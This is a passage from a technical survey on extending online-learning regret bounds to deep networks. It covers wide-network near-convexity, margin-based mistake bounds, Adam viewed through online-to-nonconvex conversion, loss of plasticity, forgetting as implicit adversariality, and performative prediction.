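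The second bound is the closest in this section to ordinary network training, because it needs no oracle and no stored data. If f_t is the expected loss on the current task, a stream with few task changes also has little gradient variation. But a network usually trains on a small batch of examples at a time, and the framework counts differences between batches as variation, whereas Besbes and colleagues treat them as noise. If the gradients of successive batches differ by 0.1, the total variation over 10,000 rounds is about 1,000, and the bound rises to 0.9 per round, which is almost useless because no gradient here is longer than 1.

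A learner can predict badly even where the gradient is exactly zero. In the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², a learner that stays at (0, 0) has no local regret but has a loss of 1 in every round. A change of task can also lead to large losses with little local regret. Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Training on a first task, where the correct output is 1, has brought w to 10. In the second task, the correct output is 0. The squared error is now almost 1, but its slope is only about 0.00009. With a step size of 1/2, gradient descent needs about 22,000 rounds to bring w back to 0. Over the first 10,000 rounds, the learner's total loss is almost 10,000, while its local regret is about 1.2.

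## Three routes from regret bounds to deep networks

On general non-convex losses, Follow the Perturbed Leader needs an optimisation oracle, and low local regret guarantees only small gradients. Researchers have got further by using special properties of neural networks or their training. Some have shown that the loss of a very wide network is almost convex near its starting weights. Others have bounded the number of mistakes on data labelled by a network whose neurons separate the inputs clearly. A third group has applied regret bounds to the steps a training algorithm takes rather than the weights it reaches.

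### Very wide networks that barely move

Convexity enters the gradient descent proof through a single inequality, so a loss that slightly violates it does only slight harm. In their work on deep online learning, Chen and colleagues call a loss f ε-nearly convex on a set W if

f(w) − f(u) ≤ ∇f(w) · (w − u) + ε for all w and u in W.

Each round then adds at most ε to the bound, and the rest of the proof stays the same, so the regret is at most DG√T + εT.

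To see why width helps, take a network with one hidden layer of m units and the output

(1/√m) Σ a_r σ(w_r · x).

The input x has length 1. Each a_r is a fixed random sign, and the learner trains only the vectors w_r. The function σ is smooth, and neither its slope nor the rate at which its slope changes exceeds 1. Suppose training moves the weights by a total distance R. Small changes in many units can add up, so the output can change by as much as R, however wide the network is. For each unit, the error of a linear approximation is at most half the square of the distance w_r moves. These errors sum to at most R²/2, and the factor 1/√m reduces that to R²/(2√m). With R = 1 and a million units, the output can change by 1, but the linear approximation is off by at most 0.0005.

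Training is in the lazy regime, also called the neural tangent kernel regime, if the weights move so little that this approximation stays accurate. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights then hardly changes, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are by the inner product of their output gradients at the starting weights.

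A convex loss of a linear output is convex in the weights, so the loss of a wide network is nearly convex. Two points in a ball of radius R are at most 2R apart, which gives an approximation error of at most 2R²/√m. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of output, then ε = 2LR²/√m. Far from the start, the loss may be as non-convex as ever, so the learner has to stay in the ball and projects back onto it after any step that leaves it. The regret bound for this network is

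3LR√T + 2LR²T/√m.

For L = R = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 500 with 10,000 hidden units and 320 with a million. With 10,000 units, the second term adds 0.02 per round however long the stream is, so the bound is sublinear in T only if the network gets wider as T grows.

### The price in width

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues covers networks with H hidden layers of m units, d outputs and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by 0. The learner runs projected online gradient descent on the hidden layers, while the input and output weights keep their random starting values. With high probability over the random start, the regret against the best fixed network in the ball is at most of order

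k³LH√(dT)/γ + k⁴LH^(5/2)√d · T/(γ^(4/3) m^(1/6)),

up to logarithmic factors.

The numbers k and γ describe how much the networks in the ball can express. For any k inputs at least γ apart, and any labels between −1 and 1, some network in the ball must fit the labels as closely as desired. Chen and colleagues call the largest such k the interpolation dimension. It is a stricter measure than the VC dimension, for which a single set of k inputs is enough. Linear classifiers in 100 dimensions have VC dimension 101, but their interpolation dimension is only 2, because they can't label the middle of three points on a line differently from the outer two.

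The proof that a ball can fit any k points requires the width m to be at least of order k^24 H^12/γ^8. For k = 10, the factor k^24 alone is 10^24, and a hidden layer of that width has 10^48 weights. The regret bound contains this factor to the power 3/2, which is k^36, or 10^36. Making the second term of the regret ten times smaller also takes a network a million times wider.

The network's size is polynomial in k, whereas Hedge needs 2^k weights to learn any yes-or-no function of an input with k possible values. But for k = 100, the polynomial k^36 is 10^72, far larger than 2^k, which is about 10^30. These widths are sufficient for the proof, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Chen and colleagues leave tighter bounds as an open question.

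The theorem requires inputs of length 1 and convex losses, but an opponent can otherwise choose both freely. For a good random start, the loss is nearly convex for every possible input at once, so the same starting weights work on every stream, and the bound holds even against an adaptive opponent that knows them.

The comparator is much more restrictive because it is one fixed network in the same small ball, so it does badly if the labels flip halfway through the stream. The near-convexity inequality holds for any two points in the ball, which suggests that the earlier proof for moving comparators would also work with an extra εT term, but Chen and colleagues prove only the static version. Even a moving comparator would have to stay in the ball, where the network's features are practically fixed.

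Chen and colleagues were motivated by control, where a network steers a physical system over many episodes. The network's actions affect the state of the system, which would normally make the problem harder. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving the network only past disturbances as input, which its actions don't affect. For systems with linear dynamics, which may change from step to step, this method gives a similar regret bound. The required network width grows as K^46, where K is the number of steps in an episode.

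### Mistake bounds for networks with a margin

Daniely and colleagues don't need a wide network or random initialization. An opponent chooses inputs from a ball of radius 1, and an unknown target network of sign neurons labels them. Each neuron in the target network's first layer divides the inputs along a hyperplane.

Without further assumptions, the number of mistakes can be infinite. A single neuron with one input is a threshold rule, and the midpoint sequence makes every learner of such rules keep making mistakes. A margin prevents this. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and must be at least 0.01 from the threshold, then after about six halvings the interval where the threshold can lie is too short for its midpoint to be an allowed input.

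Daniely and colleagues assume that every input lies at least γ from the hyperplane of every first-layer neuron. Let N be the size of the largest set of points in the d-dimensional ball such that, for every two points in the set, some hyperplane separates them and stays at least γ from all the points in the set. Their learner makes at most N/γ² mistakes, up to logarithmic factors, and for some target networks every learner makes about N mistakes.

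N is usually very large. With γ = 0.01 and d = 10, the ball contains a grid of points spaced 0.02 apart, with about 32 points along each axis and about 10^15 in total. Hyperplanes halfway between neighbouring rows separate the points with the required margin. A large enough target network can assign any labels to these points, so an opponent can make a deterministic learner err on every one.

Either of two stronger assumptions removes the dependence on d:

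- The labels depend on only k directions in the input space. The bound is then (1.5/γ)^k/γ², up to logarithmic factors. For k = 2 and γ = 0.1, this is 22,500 mistakes, even if the inputs have a million coordinates.
- Every neuron in every layer has margin γ. For a network of depth L and Y possible labels, the bound is of order (log Y)/γ^(4L+2), again up to logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.1, the factor 1/γ^(4L+2) is a million for depth 1 and 10^14 for depth 3.

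The proof for the second case uses the margins to remove most of the target network's neurons. It is an open question whether the bound has to grow exponentially with depth. The known lower bound for some networks is only of order 1/γ² or d, whichever is smaller.

If the learner doesn't know the margin or which of the two assumptions holds, it can run learners for both and combine their predictions by Weighted Majority, a voting method related to Hedge. The number of mistakes is then at most on the order of the fourth power of the smaller bound. For a bound of 22,500, that is about 2.6 × 10^17, which is too large to be useful. If the opponent may also change some of the labels, a randomised learner has regret of order √(MT), up to logarithmic factors, where M is the mistake bound for correct labels and T is the number of rounds. With M = 22,500 and a million rounds, √(MT) is 150,000, or 0.15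 per round.

These bounds hold for any order of the inputs, so if a single target network labels all the tasks correctly, the learner makes at most M mistakes in total, however often it returns to old tasks. It may still forget a task, but only a limited number of times. If two tasks give the same input different labels, no such network exists and the bound doesn't apply.

These learners don't use gradient descent, which couldn't train the target networks directly because the sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump. Daniely and colleagues point out that, with a margin, a smooth activation can replace the sign function if the two agree outside it. This extends the results to more target networks, but the learner still doesn't use gradients. They also discuss an earlier regret bound for networks with smooth activations, which shows that a suitable learner exists but doesn't provide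 an algorithm.

### Choosing the updates instead of the weights

*Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion* (Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona, 2023) applies online learning to ordinary gradient training. The online learner chooses the change in the weights at each step, rather than the weights themselves as in online-to-batch conversion.

Let F(x) be the expected loss of the weights x on an example from one fixed distribution. Each step n has three parts:

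1. The learner chooses an update Δ_n of length at most D, and the weights move from x_{n−1} to x_n = x_{n−1} + Δ_n.
2. The algorithm picks a random point on the segment between x_{n−1} and x_n, draws a new example, and computes the gradient g_n of its loss at that point.
3. The learner pays g_n · Δ_n.

This loss is linear in Δ_n, so it is convex however irregular F is. Its expected value is F(x_n) − F(x_{n−1}), because the average slope along a segment times the segment's length equals the change in F. In expectation, the learner's losses therefore add up to the total change in F, which can't be below F* − F(x_0), where F* is the lowest possible value of F.

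We divide M steps into K blocks of T steps each. In block k, we compare the learner with a fixed update u_k of length D that points directly against the average gradient of F in that block. Choosing u_k throughout the block would have given a total loss of −DT·A_k, where A_k is the length of that average gradient, plus an error from the noise in the gradients. If the noise has variance σ², this error is at most Dσ√T.

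The learner's total loss is the comparators' total loss plus the learner's regret. This is called shifting regret because the comparator changes from block to block. Combining it with the lower limit on the total gives, in expectation,

F* − F(x_0) ≤ shifting regret − DT Σ A_k + DσK√T.

Moving the sum to the left and dividing by DKT = DM gives

average of A_k ≤ (F(x_0) − F*)/(DM) + shifting regret/(DM) + σ/√T.

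If the gradients in a block consistently pointed the same way, a learner with low regret would use this to reduce F. But F can fall by only a limited amount, so in most blocks the gradients must nearly cancel.

Online gradient descent, restarted after every block, has regret of at most DG√T per block, where G² is an upper bound on the mean squared length of the noisy gradients, so the regret term is at most G/√T. Suppose that F can fall by at most 1, G = 1, and training takes a million steps in 100 blocks of T = 10,000. If D = 0.0001, the points where gradients are computed in each block lie within a distance of 1 of each other. Each of the three terms is at most 0.01, so the average gradient in a typical block has a length of about 0.03 or less.

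The algorithm returns the average of the gradient points in a randomly chosen block. This is approximately a (δ, ε)-stationary point, meaning that some set of points centred on it, all within distance δ, has an average gradient of length at most ε. Ordinary stationarity is too strong a requirement for ReLU networks, because their losses have kinks. For example, |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, but the slopes at −0.01 and 0.01 average to zero. If the gradient of F changes by at most H per unit of distance, the gradient at a (δ, ε)-stationary point has length at most ε + Hδ.

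Finding such a point takes on the order of 1/(ε³δ) gradients, down from a previous best of 1/(ε⁴δ). Cutkosky and colleagues prove that the new rate is optimal over a wide range of ε and δ. The resulting algorithm resembles stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a standard training method that keeps part of the previous step. It runs gradient descent on the updates, setting Δ_{n+1} to Δ_n − ηg_n and shortening the result if it is longer than D, so each update combines many past gradients. The main difference is that the algorithm computes the gradient at a random point between two sets of weights.

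As with local regret, the result doesn't guarantee a low loss.

### Adam as an online learner

Adam, the widely used optimiser, adjusts the step for each weight separately. Without the correction it applies early in training, its update for one weight after t gradients is

−α × (Σ β₁^(t−s) g_s) / √(Σ β₂^(t−s) g_s²),

where both sums run over s from 1 to t. The constants β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1 and determine how quickly old gradients lose influence.

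Ahn and Cutkosky (2024), in *Adam with model exponential moving average is effective for nonconvex optimization*, derive almost the same update from the conversion. They use follow-the-regularised-leader, which chooses the update z with the lowest total past loss plus a penalty for large values. The derivation has three steps:

1. For linear losses v_s · z and a penalty of z²/(2η), the best choice is z = −η Σ v_s.
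2. The step size is η = D/√(Σ v_s²), so multiplying all the gradients by the same number doesn't change the update.
3. Recent gradients should count more because the best direction changes as the weights move. The learner therefore uses v_s = β^(−s) g_s, which grows in weight with s.

After multiplying the numerator and denominator by β^t, the update is

z = −D × (Σ β^(t−s) g_s) / √(Σ β^(2(t−s)) g_s²).

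This is Adam with β₁ = β and β₂ = β². The discount replaces the restarts after each block.

Ahn and Cutkosky's algorithm differs from Adam in two other ways. It multiplies each step by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which makes the expected loss of the update equal to the expected change in F even though the gradient is computed at the new weights. It also clips z to between −D and D. Ahn and Cutkosky expect clipping to have no effect in practice, since gradients near convergence behave like noise and mostly cancel. But by their formula, clipping would change about a third of the updates if the gradients were pure noise and β were close to 1.

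Clipped Adam finds near-stationary points at the optimal rate when it outputs a running average of the weights. The measure of stationarity here is the length of the average gradient over a set of points, plus a penalty for how spread out the points are instead of a fixed radius. Reducing this measure to ε takes on the order of ε^(−7/2) steps. However, the theorem requires β to be very close to 1. To reduce the measure to a fifth of G + σ, the theorem uses β = 0.9999, which gives Adam a memory of about 10,000 steps, compared with about ten at the common setting of β₁ = 0.9.

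The same framework covers methods other than Adam. In *General framework for online-to-nonconvex conversion*, Ahn, Magakyan and Cutkosky (2024) apply it to schedule-free stochastic gradient descent, which averages the weights during training instead of following a planned sequence of learning rates. They prove that this method also has the optimal rate. Their analysis favours computing gradients close to the averaged weights and using large base step sizes. Both choices had worked well in practice, but the convex theory hadn't explained why.

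### Adam's settings and convergence

People rarely set β₂ to β₁² in practice. With β₁ = 0.9, the formula gives β₂ = 0.81, but Adam's original default is 0.999 and large language models often use 0.95. In *How to Set β1, β2 in Adam*, Nguyen (2025) proves regret bounds for other combinations and finds that, for a fixed β₁ and an oblivious opponent, β₂ = β₁² minimises the bound. If all gradients have the same size and β₁ = 0.9, the main term of the bound is about 14 times as large with β₂ = 0.999 as with β₂ = 0.81. Nguyen stresses that β₂ = β₁² is the best setting for the bound, and that another setting may have lower regret on a given sequence.

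In training, the gradients are not an oblivious sequence, because changing β₂ changes the updates and so the weights at which the algorithm computes later gradients. Nguyen gives an example with a reacting opponent in which β₂ > β₁² has lower regret than β₂ = β₁², because the opponent makes the losses shrink faster for the learner with the larger β₂. The example shows that the ranking can change when the opponent reacts, but it isn't evidence that a larger β₂ has this effect on real gradients.

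Xie and colleagues obtain optimal rates for a wider range of settings by also assuming that the noisy gradients are bounded. One of their theorems for clipped Adam allows any β₂ between β₁² and 1 that is not too close to either end. The number of steps required grows as β₂ approaches these limits. For β₁ = 0.9, the extra factor is about 2 if β₂ = 0.95 and about 95 if β₂ = 0.999. These figures show only the effect of β₂, because the theorem gives a useful guarantee only when β₁ is much closer to 1 than 0.9 is. Xie and colleagues also prove optimal rates for a version without clipping, which instead adds a damping term to the step size.

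*Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) gives the first convergence rate in this setting for Adam with its early-training correction and without clipping. Liu sets β₁ = β₂, which recent experiments also support, and proves a rate of T^(−2/13) over T steps. Ignoring constants, the bound takes about three million steps to reach 0.1, compared with about 3,000 for the clipped version. If β₁ = β₂ = 0.95 stays fixed, the bound never falls below roughly half the size of the gradients. The proof allows gradient noise with infinite variance, if its tails aren't too heavy, but it still needs the randomly scaled steps, and it isn't known whether an ordinary learning rate would work.

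### A reacting opponent with fixed data

The conversion involves shifting regret and a reacting opponent, and Xie and colleagues' analysis uses dynamic regret. These theorems don't explain how Adam copes with changing data, because in them every example is an independent draw from one distribution and F never changes. The opponent reacts because each update moves the weights to a point with different gradients, and the comparator changes because the best direction depends on the current weights. Gradient descent and follow-the-regularised-leader make no random choices and have regret bounds for every sequence of gradients, so their bounds still hold when the opponent reacts.

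The proof relies on a fixed objective when it adds up the changes in F. If the objective changes between steps, the loss can jump while the weights stay the same. The learner's losses don't include these jumps, but every upward jump lets the objective fall further, so the bound must add the total height of the jumps to F(x_0) − F*.

Suppose a new task raises the loss by 1 every 1,000 steps. With the earlier settings, the first term of the bound is about 10, even though no gradient of F is longer than 1. If the gradient points in each block must still lie within a distance of 1, the best block length for this stream is about 100 steps, and the bound stays at about 0.3 however long training lasts. Even this bound would apply only to the gradients of the current task. It would not limit the loss on the stream or the forgetting of earlier tasks, and it would not rule out a loss of plasticity.

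The three approaches make different assumptions and reach different kinds of conclusions:

| Approach | Data | Comparator | Algorithm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-convexity | Any sequence of inputs of length 1, even from an adaptive opponent | Best fixed network in a small ball around the starting weights | Projected online gradient descent on an extremely wide network | Static regret of order √T, plus a term proportional to T that shrinks with width |
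| Mistake bounds | Any sequence with a margin, labelled by one sign network | The target network, which makes no mistakes | Special learners, not gradient training | A limited number of mistakes in any order |
| Online-to-nonconvex conversion | I.i.d. examples and a fixed objective | For each block or discounted window, an update against the average gradient | Variants of momentum and Adam | A near-stationary point of the objective |

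## What long-trained networks do that the theorems leave out

Loss of plasticity is the decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks after long training on earlier ones. Unlike forgetting, it raises the loss on the current task, so it counts fully towards regret. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can be severe on streams that don't react to the learner.

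### Networks that stop learning

Dohare and colleagues turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of two-class tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They paired the classes at random, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. For each task, they trained the same convolutional network on 1,200 images for about 3,000 updates, then tested it on 200 others. On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear classifier at every step size shown.

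The linear classifier shows how well a shallow model does on these tasks, but not whether such a model would keep its plasticity. The experiment resets the output layer at every change of task, and a linear classifier has no other layer, so the classifier starts each task from scratch.

In a second experiment, a residual network learned to recognise 100 classes of small images, adding five classes at a time while still training on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it did worse, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting can't explain this, because the network kept training on the old images.

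The third experiment is closest to the online protocol. The network made a single pass over the 60,000 images of each permuted MNIST task, for up to 800 tasks. Its online accuracy rose over the first few tasks and then fell steadily. Wider networks lost less plasticity, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some within 150 tasks.

### Why convex gradient descent keeps learning

The gradient descent proof works from any starting round. If the learner is at w_s when a task begins and the task lasts N rounds, its regret on that task against any fixed u is at most

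‖w_s − u‖²/2η + ηG²N/2.

Earlier training affects this bound only through the distance from w_s to u, which is at most D. With D = G = 1, tasks of 10,000 rounds and a step size of 0.01, regret is at most 100 on each task, whether it is the first or the 2,000th.

This requires a constant step size. If the step size instead shrinks as D/(G√t), it is about 0.0002 after 2,000 such tasks, and the first term of the bound is about 2,200. A convex learner can therefore become slow too, but raising the step size again restores the guarantee.

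A network can stop learning even with a constant step size. For example, a single ReLU unit outputs max(0, w), starts at w = 1 and trains on the squared error with a step size of 0.1. In the first task the correct output is −1, so the unit's best possible output is 0. Four steps bring w to −0.18, where the slope is zero. In the second task the correct output is 1. A new unit would start with no loss, but this one still outputs 0, and because the slope is zero, w never changes and the loss is 1 in every round.

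The convexity inequality fails because the trained unit's loss is high where its gradient is zero. Distance isn't the problem, since the unit is only 1.18 away from the best weight for the second task. A linear unit that outputs w would finish the first task further away, near −1, but would then close 20% of the gap in every step. *FIRE* (2026) cites several earlier papers for the finding that linear networks don't lose plasticity.

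### Inactive units, growing weights and lost curvature

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in their networks became inactive or came to duplicate other units. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same gradients, so training keeps them identical unless something random pushes them apart. *SingularClip* (2026) describes a similar explanation for loss of plasticity, a recent theory by Joudaki and others in which gradient descent gets trapped near certain regions of weight space.

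Growing weights can also slow learning. If a network normalises a layer's output, only the direction of the layer's weight vector matters. A vector ten times as long has a gradient a tenth as large and must move ten times as far to turn through the same angle, so it turns 100 times more slowly. The network is then much like the convex learner whose step size had shrunk. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that preventing this decline in the effective learning rate reduces loss of plasticity, and that raising the rate again can restore the network's ability to learn new features.

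Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a loss of curvature underlies these problems. They measured the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, at the start of new tasks on the ImageNet stream. At task 50 the loss still curved in many directions, but by task 300 it was nearly flat in all but a few.

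Their analysis uses a linearised network, in which each component of the error is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the weights affect that component. With η = 0.01 and 3,000 steps, a component with λ = 1 practically disappears, while one with λ = 0.001 keeps 97% of its size. A network fails on a new task if too much of its initial error lies in components that shrink slowly.

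To correct an error of size 1 in a component with eigenvalue λ, the weights of the linearised network must move a distance of at least 1/√λ, which is 100 for λ = 0.0001. The convex regret bound still holds for such a network, but it contains the square of that distance, so it is loose when λ is small. The near-convex theorem for very wide networks avoids this case because it compares the learner only with networks in a small ball around the starting weights.

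Prakash and colleagues found that existing remedies preserve curvature, even those designed to fix another problem, such as inactive units. This is consistent with a common mechanism, but it doesn't show that curvature is the cause, because the remedies also limit weight growth or keep units active.

How quickly the data change also matters. Most of these experiments switch tasks abruptly, but *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is a smaller problem when the change is gradual, and that blending successive tasks into each other can reduce it. A variation budget can't capture this difference, because replacing one loss function with another uses the same amount of the budget whether it happens in one round or in 1,000 equal steps.

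### Resets, penalties and noise

The simplest remedy is L2 regularisation, which pulls all the weights towards zero at every step. On the ImageNet stream, it let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Shrink and Perturb adds small random changes to the weights, which can separate duplicate units.

Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units during ordinary training. It rates a unit by the average size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A reset unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are set to zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network has learned. It can't be reset again for a fixed number of updates. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment, where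 Shrink and Perturb only reduced it.

Prakash and colleagues combine L2 regularisation with a term that keeps the features in each layer diverse. The combination matched or exceeded existing methods on their supervised and reinforcement learning benchmarks.

The evidence on normalisation is mixed. Dohare and colleagues found that it made the loss of plasticity worse, as did dropout and the Adam optimiser. Prakash and colleagues cite work in which layer normalisation was highly effective when combined with L2 regularisation. This may be because normalisation makes the effective learning rate fall as weights grow, and the L2 penalty stops them from growing.

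### Language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us from Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-style models on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens (word pieces) of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

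All the models, which ranged from 5 million to 314 million parameters excluding word embeddings, eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. The larger models improved before they declined, the largest by more than 1.5%. Larger models took longer to start declining, but doubling the parameters less than doubled that time.

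Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser at every change of language, so momentum left over from the previous language can't explain the decline. They measured weight growth, inactive units and attention heads that were no longer useful, but found no single cause. Their models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the experiment doesn't show how serious the effect would be at that scale.

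They also found a loss of plasticity when they mixed the languages throughout training, which kept the distribution fixed. The failure can therefore occur without an opponent that reacts to the learner or changes the distribution. Online-to-batch conversion doesn't rule it out either, because its guarantee covers only new data from the training distribution, which didn't include Vietnamese.

### When a new task damages the old one like an attack

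Depth also changes how networks forget. In the linear regression model, forgetting depends on the angles between the tasks' solution sets. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that networks with more than one layer also forget because the gradients of a new task point towards the directions in which the old task's loss rises fastest.

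Suppose the network has reached a minimum of the old task's loss. Training on the new task then moves the weights by Δ, and the old loss rises by approximately

½ × α × ‖Δ‖² × (average curvature of the old loss).

The alignment α is the curvature along Δ divided by the average curvature over all directions. A random movement has an α of about 1. If the old loss is sharply curved in one direction out of 1,000 and flat in the rest, a movement in that direction has an α of 1,000.

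Peng and colleagues trained three types of image network on two successive sets of classes. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the first update on the new task lay in the 0.06% of directions where the old task's loss was most curved, about 170 times the share expected of a random movement. This alignment persisted over the 80 steps they tracked and increased forgetting roughly a thousandfold. It also appeared when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences, so similarity between the tasks' data can't fully explain it.

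The proposed cause is easiest to see in a network with two separate paths, whose output is a₁w₁x₁ + a₂w₂x₂. Suppose the old task needed only the first path, and training on it left a₁ = w₁ = 1 and a₂ = w₂ = 0.01. If the inputs are independent with variance 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the curvature of the old loss is a₁² = 1 with respect to w₁ and a₂² = 0.0001 with respect to w₂. Suppose the new task needs only the second path, with correct output x₂. The gradient of the new loss is 1 for w₁ and about −0.01 for w₂, because backpropagation multiplies each weight's gradient by the other weight in its path. The first step therefore changes almost only the path the old task relies on. In a single-layer network with output c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, both curvatures would be 1 and the two gradients would be about the same size.

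In larger networks, training with L2 regularisation leaves weight matrices that pass on strongly only a few combinations of their inputs. Peng and colleagues prove for deep linear networks that α is at least about

(number of weights) / (2 × input dimension × effective rank).

The effective rank is roughly the number of strong combinations. With 784 inputs, two square layers and an effective rank of 10, the bound is about 78. With one layer, the bound is 1/2, which implies no special alignment. The proof covers only the first step on a new task whose inputs are a random rotation of the old ones. How the alignment arises in non-linear networks is still open.

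Existing gradient projection methods restrict the weight changes to those that don't affect a layer's response to old inputs. This reduces α from about 1,000 to about 100, but it deals only with the signals that pass forwards through the network. Peng and colleagues' addition, backGP, also restricts the changes to those that affect a layer's output only where the old loss is insensitive to it. These are their results for one projection method, NSCL, on 100 image classes split into 20 tasks:

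| Method | Accuracy just after each task | Change on earlier tasks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCL | 89.3% | −14.0 points | 76.0% |
| With a penalty on low-rank weights | 93.1% | −10.7 points | 82.9% |
| With the penalty and backGP | 91.2% | −0.9 points | 90.3% |

backGP nearly eliminated forgetting at a cost of about two points of accuracy on new tasks.

Peng and colleagues compare training on a new task to an adversarial attack, but the data source is still oblivious. The loss function f_t is fixed in advance, and its gradient at w_t depends on where earlier training left the weights. The learner's own update rule therefore moves the weights in the vulnerable directions. This is why changing the update rule helps, whereas hiding the network's predictions from the data source would not.

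### Lazy and rich training

The near-convex theorem covers only lazy training, not rich training, in which the network learns new features. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared the two in three-layer linear networks with ten inputs and between 32 and 1,024 units per hidden layer. The lazy and rich networks can represent the same functions and differ only in how the output and the learning rate scale with width. The correct answers came from another network whose weights drifted in a random walk.

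Whether old data helped depended on the version, even though the functions were the same. Instability, the joint learner's extra final error, was several orders of magnitude higher in the lazy networks. If instability alone rose a hundredfold, the critical task duration in the earlier example would fall from 2,500 steps to 25.

Part of the measured gap may come from a difference in scale. The network that generates the answers uses the same scaling as the learner, so in the rich version its outputs are smaller by a factor of √m for m hidden units. This makes squared errors up to 1,024 times smaller before any training. But rescaling errors can't turn helpful data into harmful data, so the shift in the boundary between the two is stronger evidence than the size of the gap.

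This is a problem for the near-convex theory even in a case where it should work well. Lazy and rich networks can learn the same linear functions, but a regret bound for the lazy network is little help in deciding when the rich one should use old data.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* found the opposite pattern for forgetting. It trained residual networks on successive pairs of image classes without replay, using a parameter that sets how lazy (0) or rich (1) the training is. Forgetting rose sharply when the parameter exceeded about 0.1, and final accuracy was best near that value. When all the classes were available at once, richer training was always better. The two results are compatible because one concerns forgetting in sequential training and the other concerns final error in joint training.

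Wider networks forgot less only under the lazy scaling. Long training weakens even this benefit, because more steps and larger learning rates change the features more. The projection step in the near-convex theorem prevents these changes, but ordinary training doesn't include it.

### An optimiser derived from online learning

Theory can still suggest better algorithms where its guarantees don't apply. In *Fast TRAC*, Muppidi, Zhang and Yang (2024) built an optimiser from online convex optimisation methods that don't require knowing in advance how far the comparator is from the starting point. They tested it on reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions and learns from the rewards.

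TRAC runs on top of an ordinary optimiser such as Adam. If θ_start is the vector of random starting weights and θ_Adam is Adam's proposal, TRAC uses

θ = θ_start + S(θ_Adam − θ_start).

The number S is usually between 0 and 1, so the weights stay closer to their starting point than they would under Adam. To choose S, TRAC takes the dot product of the current gradient and the weights' displacement from the start. A positive product means that moving back would lower the loss, and S falls when positive products dominate. TRAC runs several copies of this rule, each discounting the past at a different rate, and adds up their outputs, so the user doesn't need to know how quickly the tasks change.

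In the game StarPilot, the level changed every two million steps. In the Atari test, the whole game changed every four million. In CartPole, where the network balances a pole, a new random distortion of its observations began every 200 steps. The total rewards, in units of 100,000, were:

| Environment | Adam | Adam with CReLU | TRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 3.4 | 3.6 | 12.5 |
| CartPole | 5.1 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
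| Atari (games with nine actions) | 3.9 | 17.0 | 20.2 |

CReLU is an activation function designed to keep units from becoming inactive. TRAC had the highest total in all nine environments, though it can be slower than Adam at the start.

Muppidi and colleagues suggest that TRAC's success is evidence of "hidden convexity" in these problems. A simpler explanation is that TRAC keeps the weights near a point from which the network can still learn, as L2 regularisation does. On three control problems, TRAC performed about as well as a fixed penalty tuned for each problem, but the best penalty varied between problems and even between tasks. The theory contributed a way to set how strongly the weights are pulled toward that point during training, without trial runs. MECHANIC, an earlier optimiser based on the same theory, also reduced the loss of plasticity and performed only slightly worse than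 TRAC.

Regret bounds do not cover these experiments, because the losses are not convex. The streams are also not fully oblivious, because in reinforcement learning the data within each task depend on the learner's actions.

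## When a network's outputs change the data it learns from next

A learner's outputs can affect its later data in ordinary prediction as well as in reinforcement learning. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives several examples. A music service's playlists influence what people listen to, and the effect builds up over many versions of the recommender. A bank's credit model affects what applicants report about themselves. Schools often offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, which changes who graduates.

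Models also learn from the outputs of earlier models. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that estimated that AI wrote 37–39% of the text on Medium and Quora in October 2024, up from about 2% in early 2022. The paper also describes moderation systems that use an older model's decisions as the correct labels.

Whether a stream is oblivious depends on which learner trains on it. When a language model learns by reinforcement, the current model generates each batch of answers that it then trains on. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a second model trained on the batches saved from a first model's run, in their original order, with one update per batch and no reward labels. The second model's outputs did not affect these batches, so the stream was oblivious for that model. Its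 accuracy closely followed that of the first model on four benchmarks.

### How low regret can hide a bad choice

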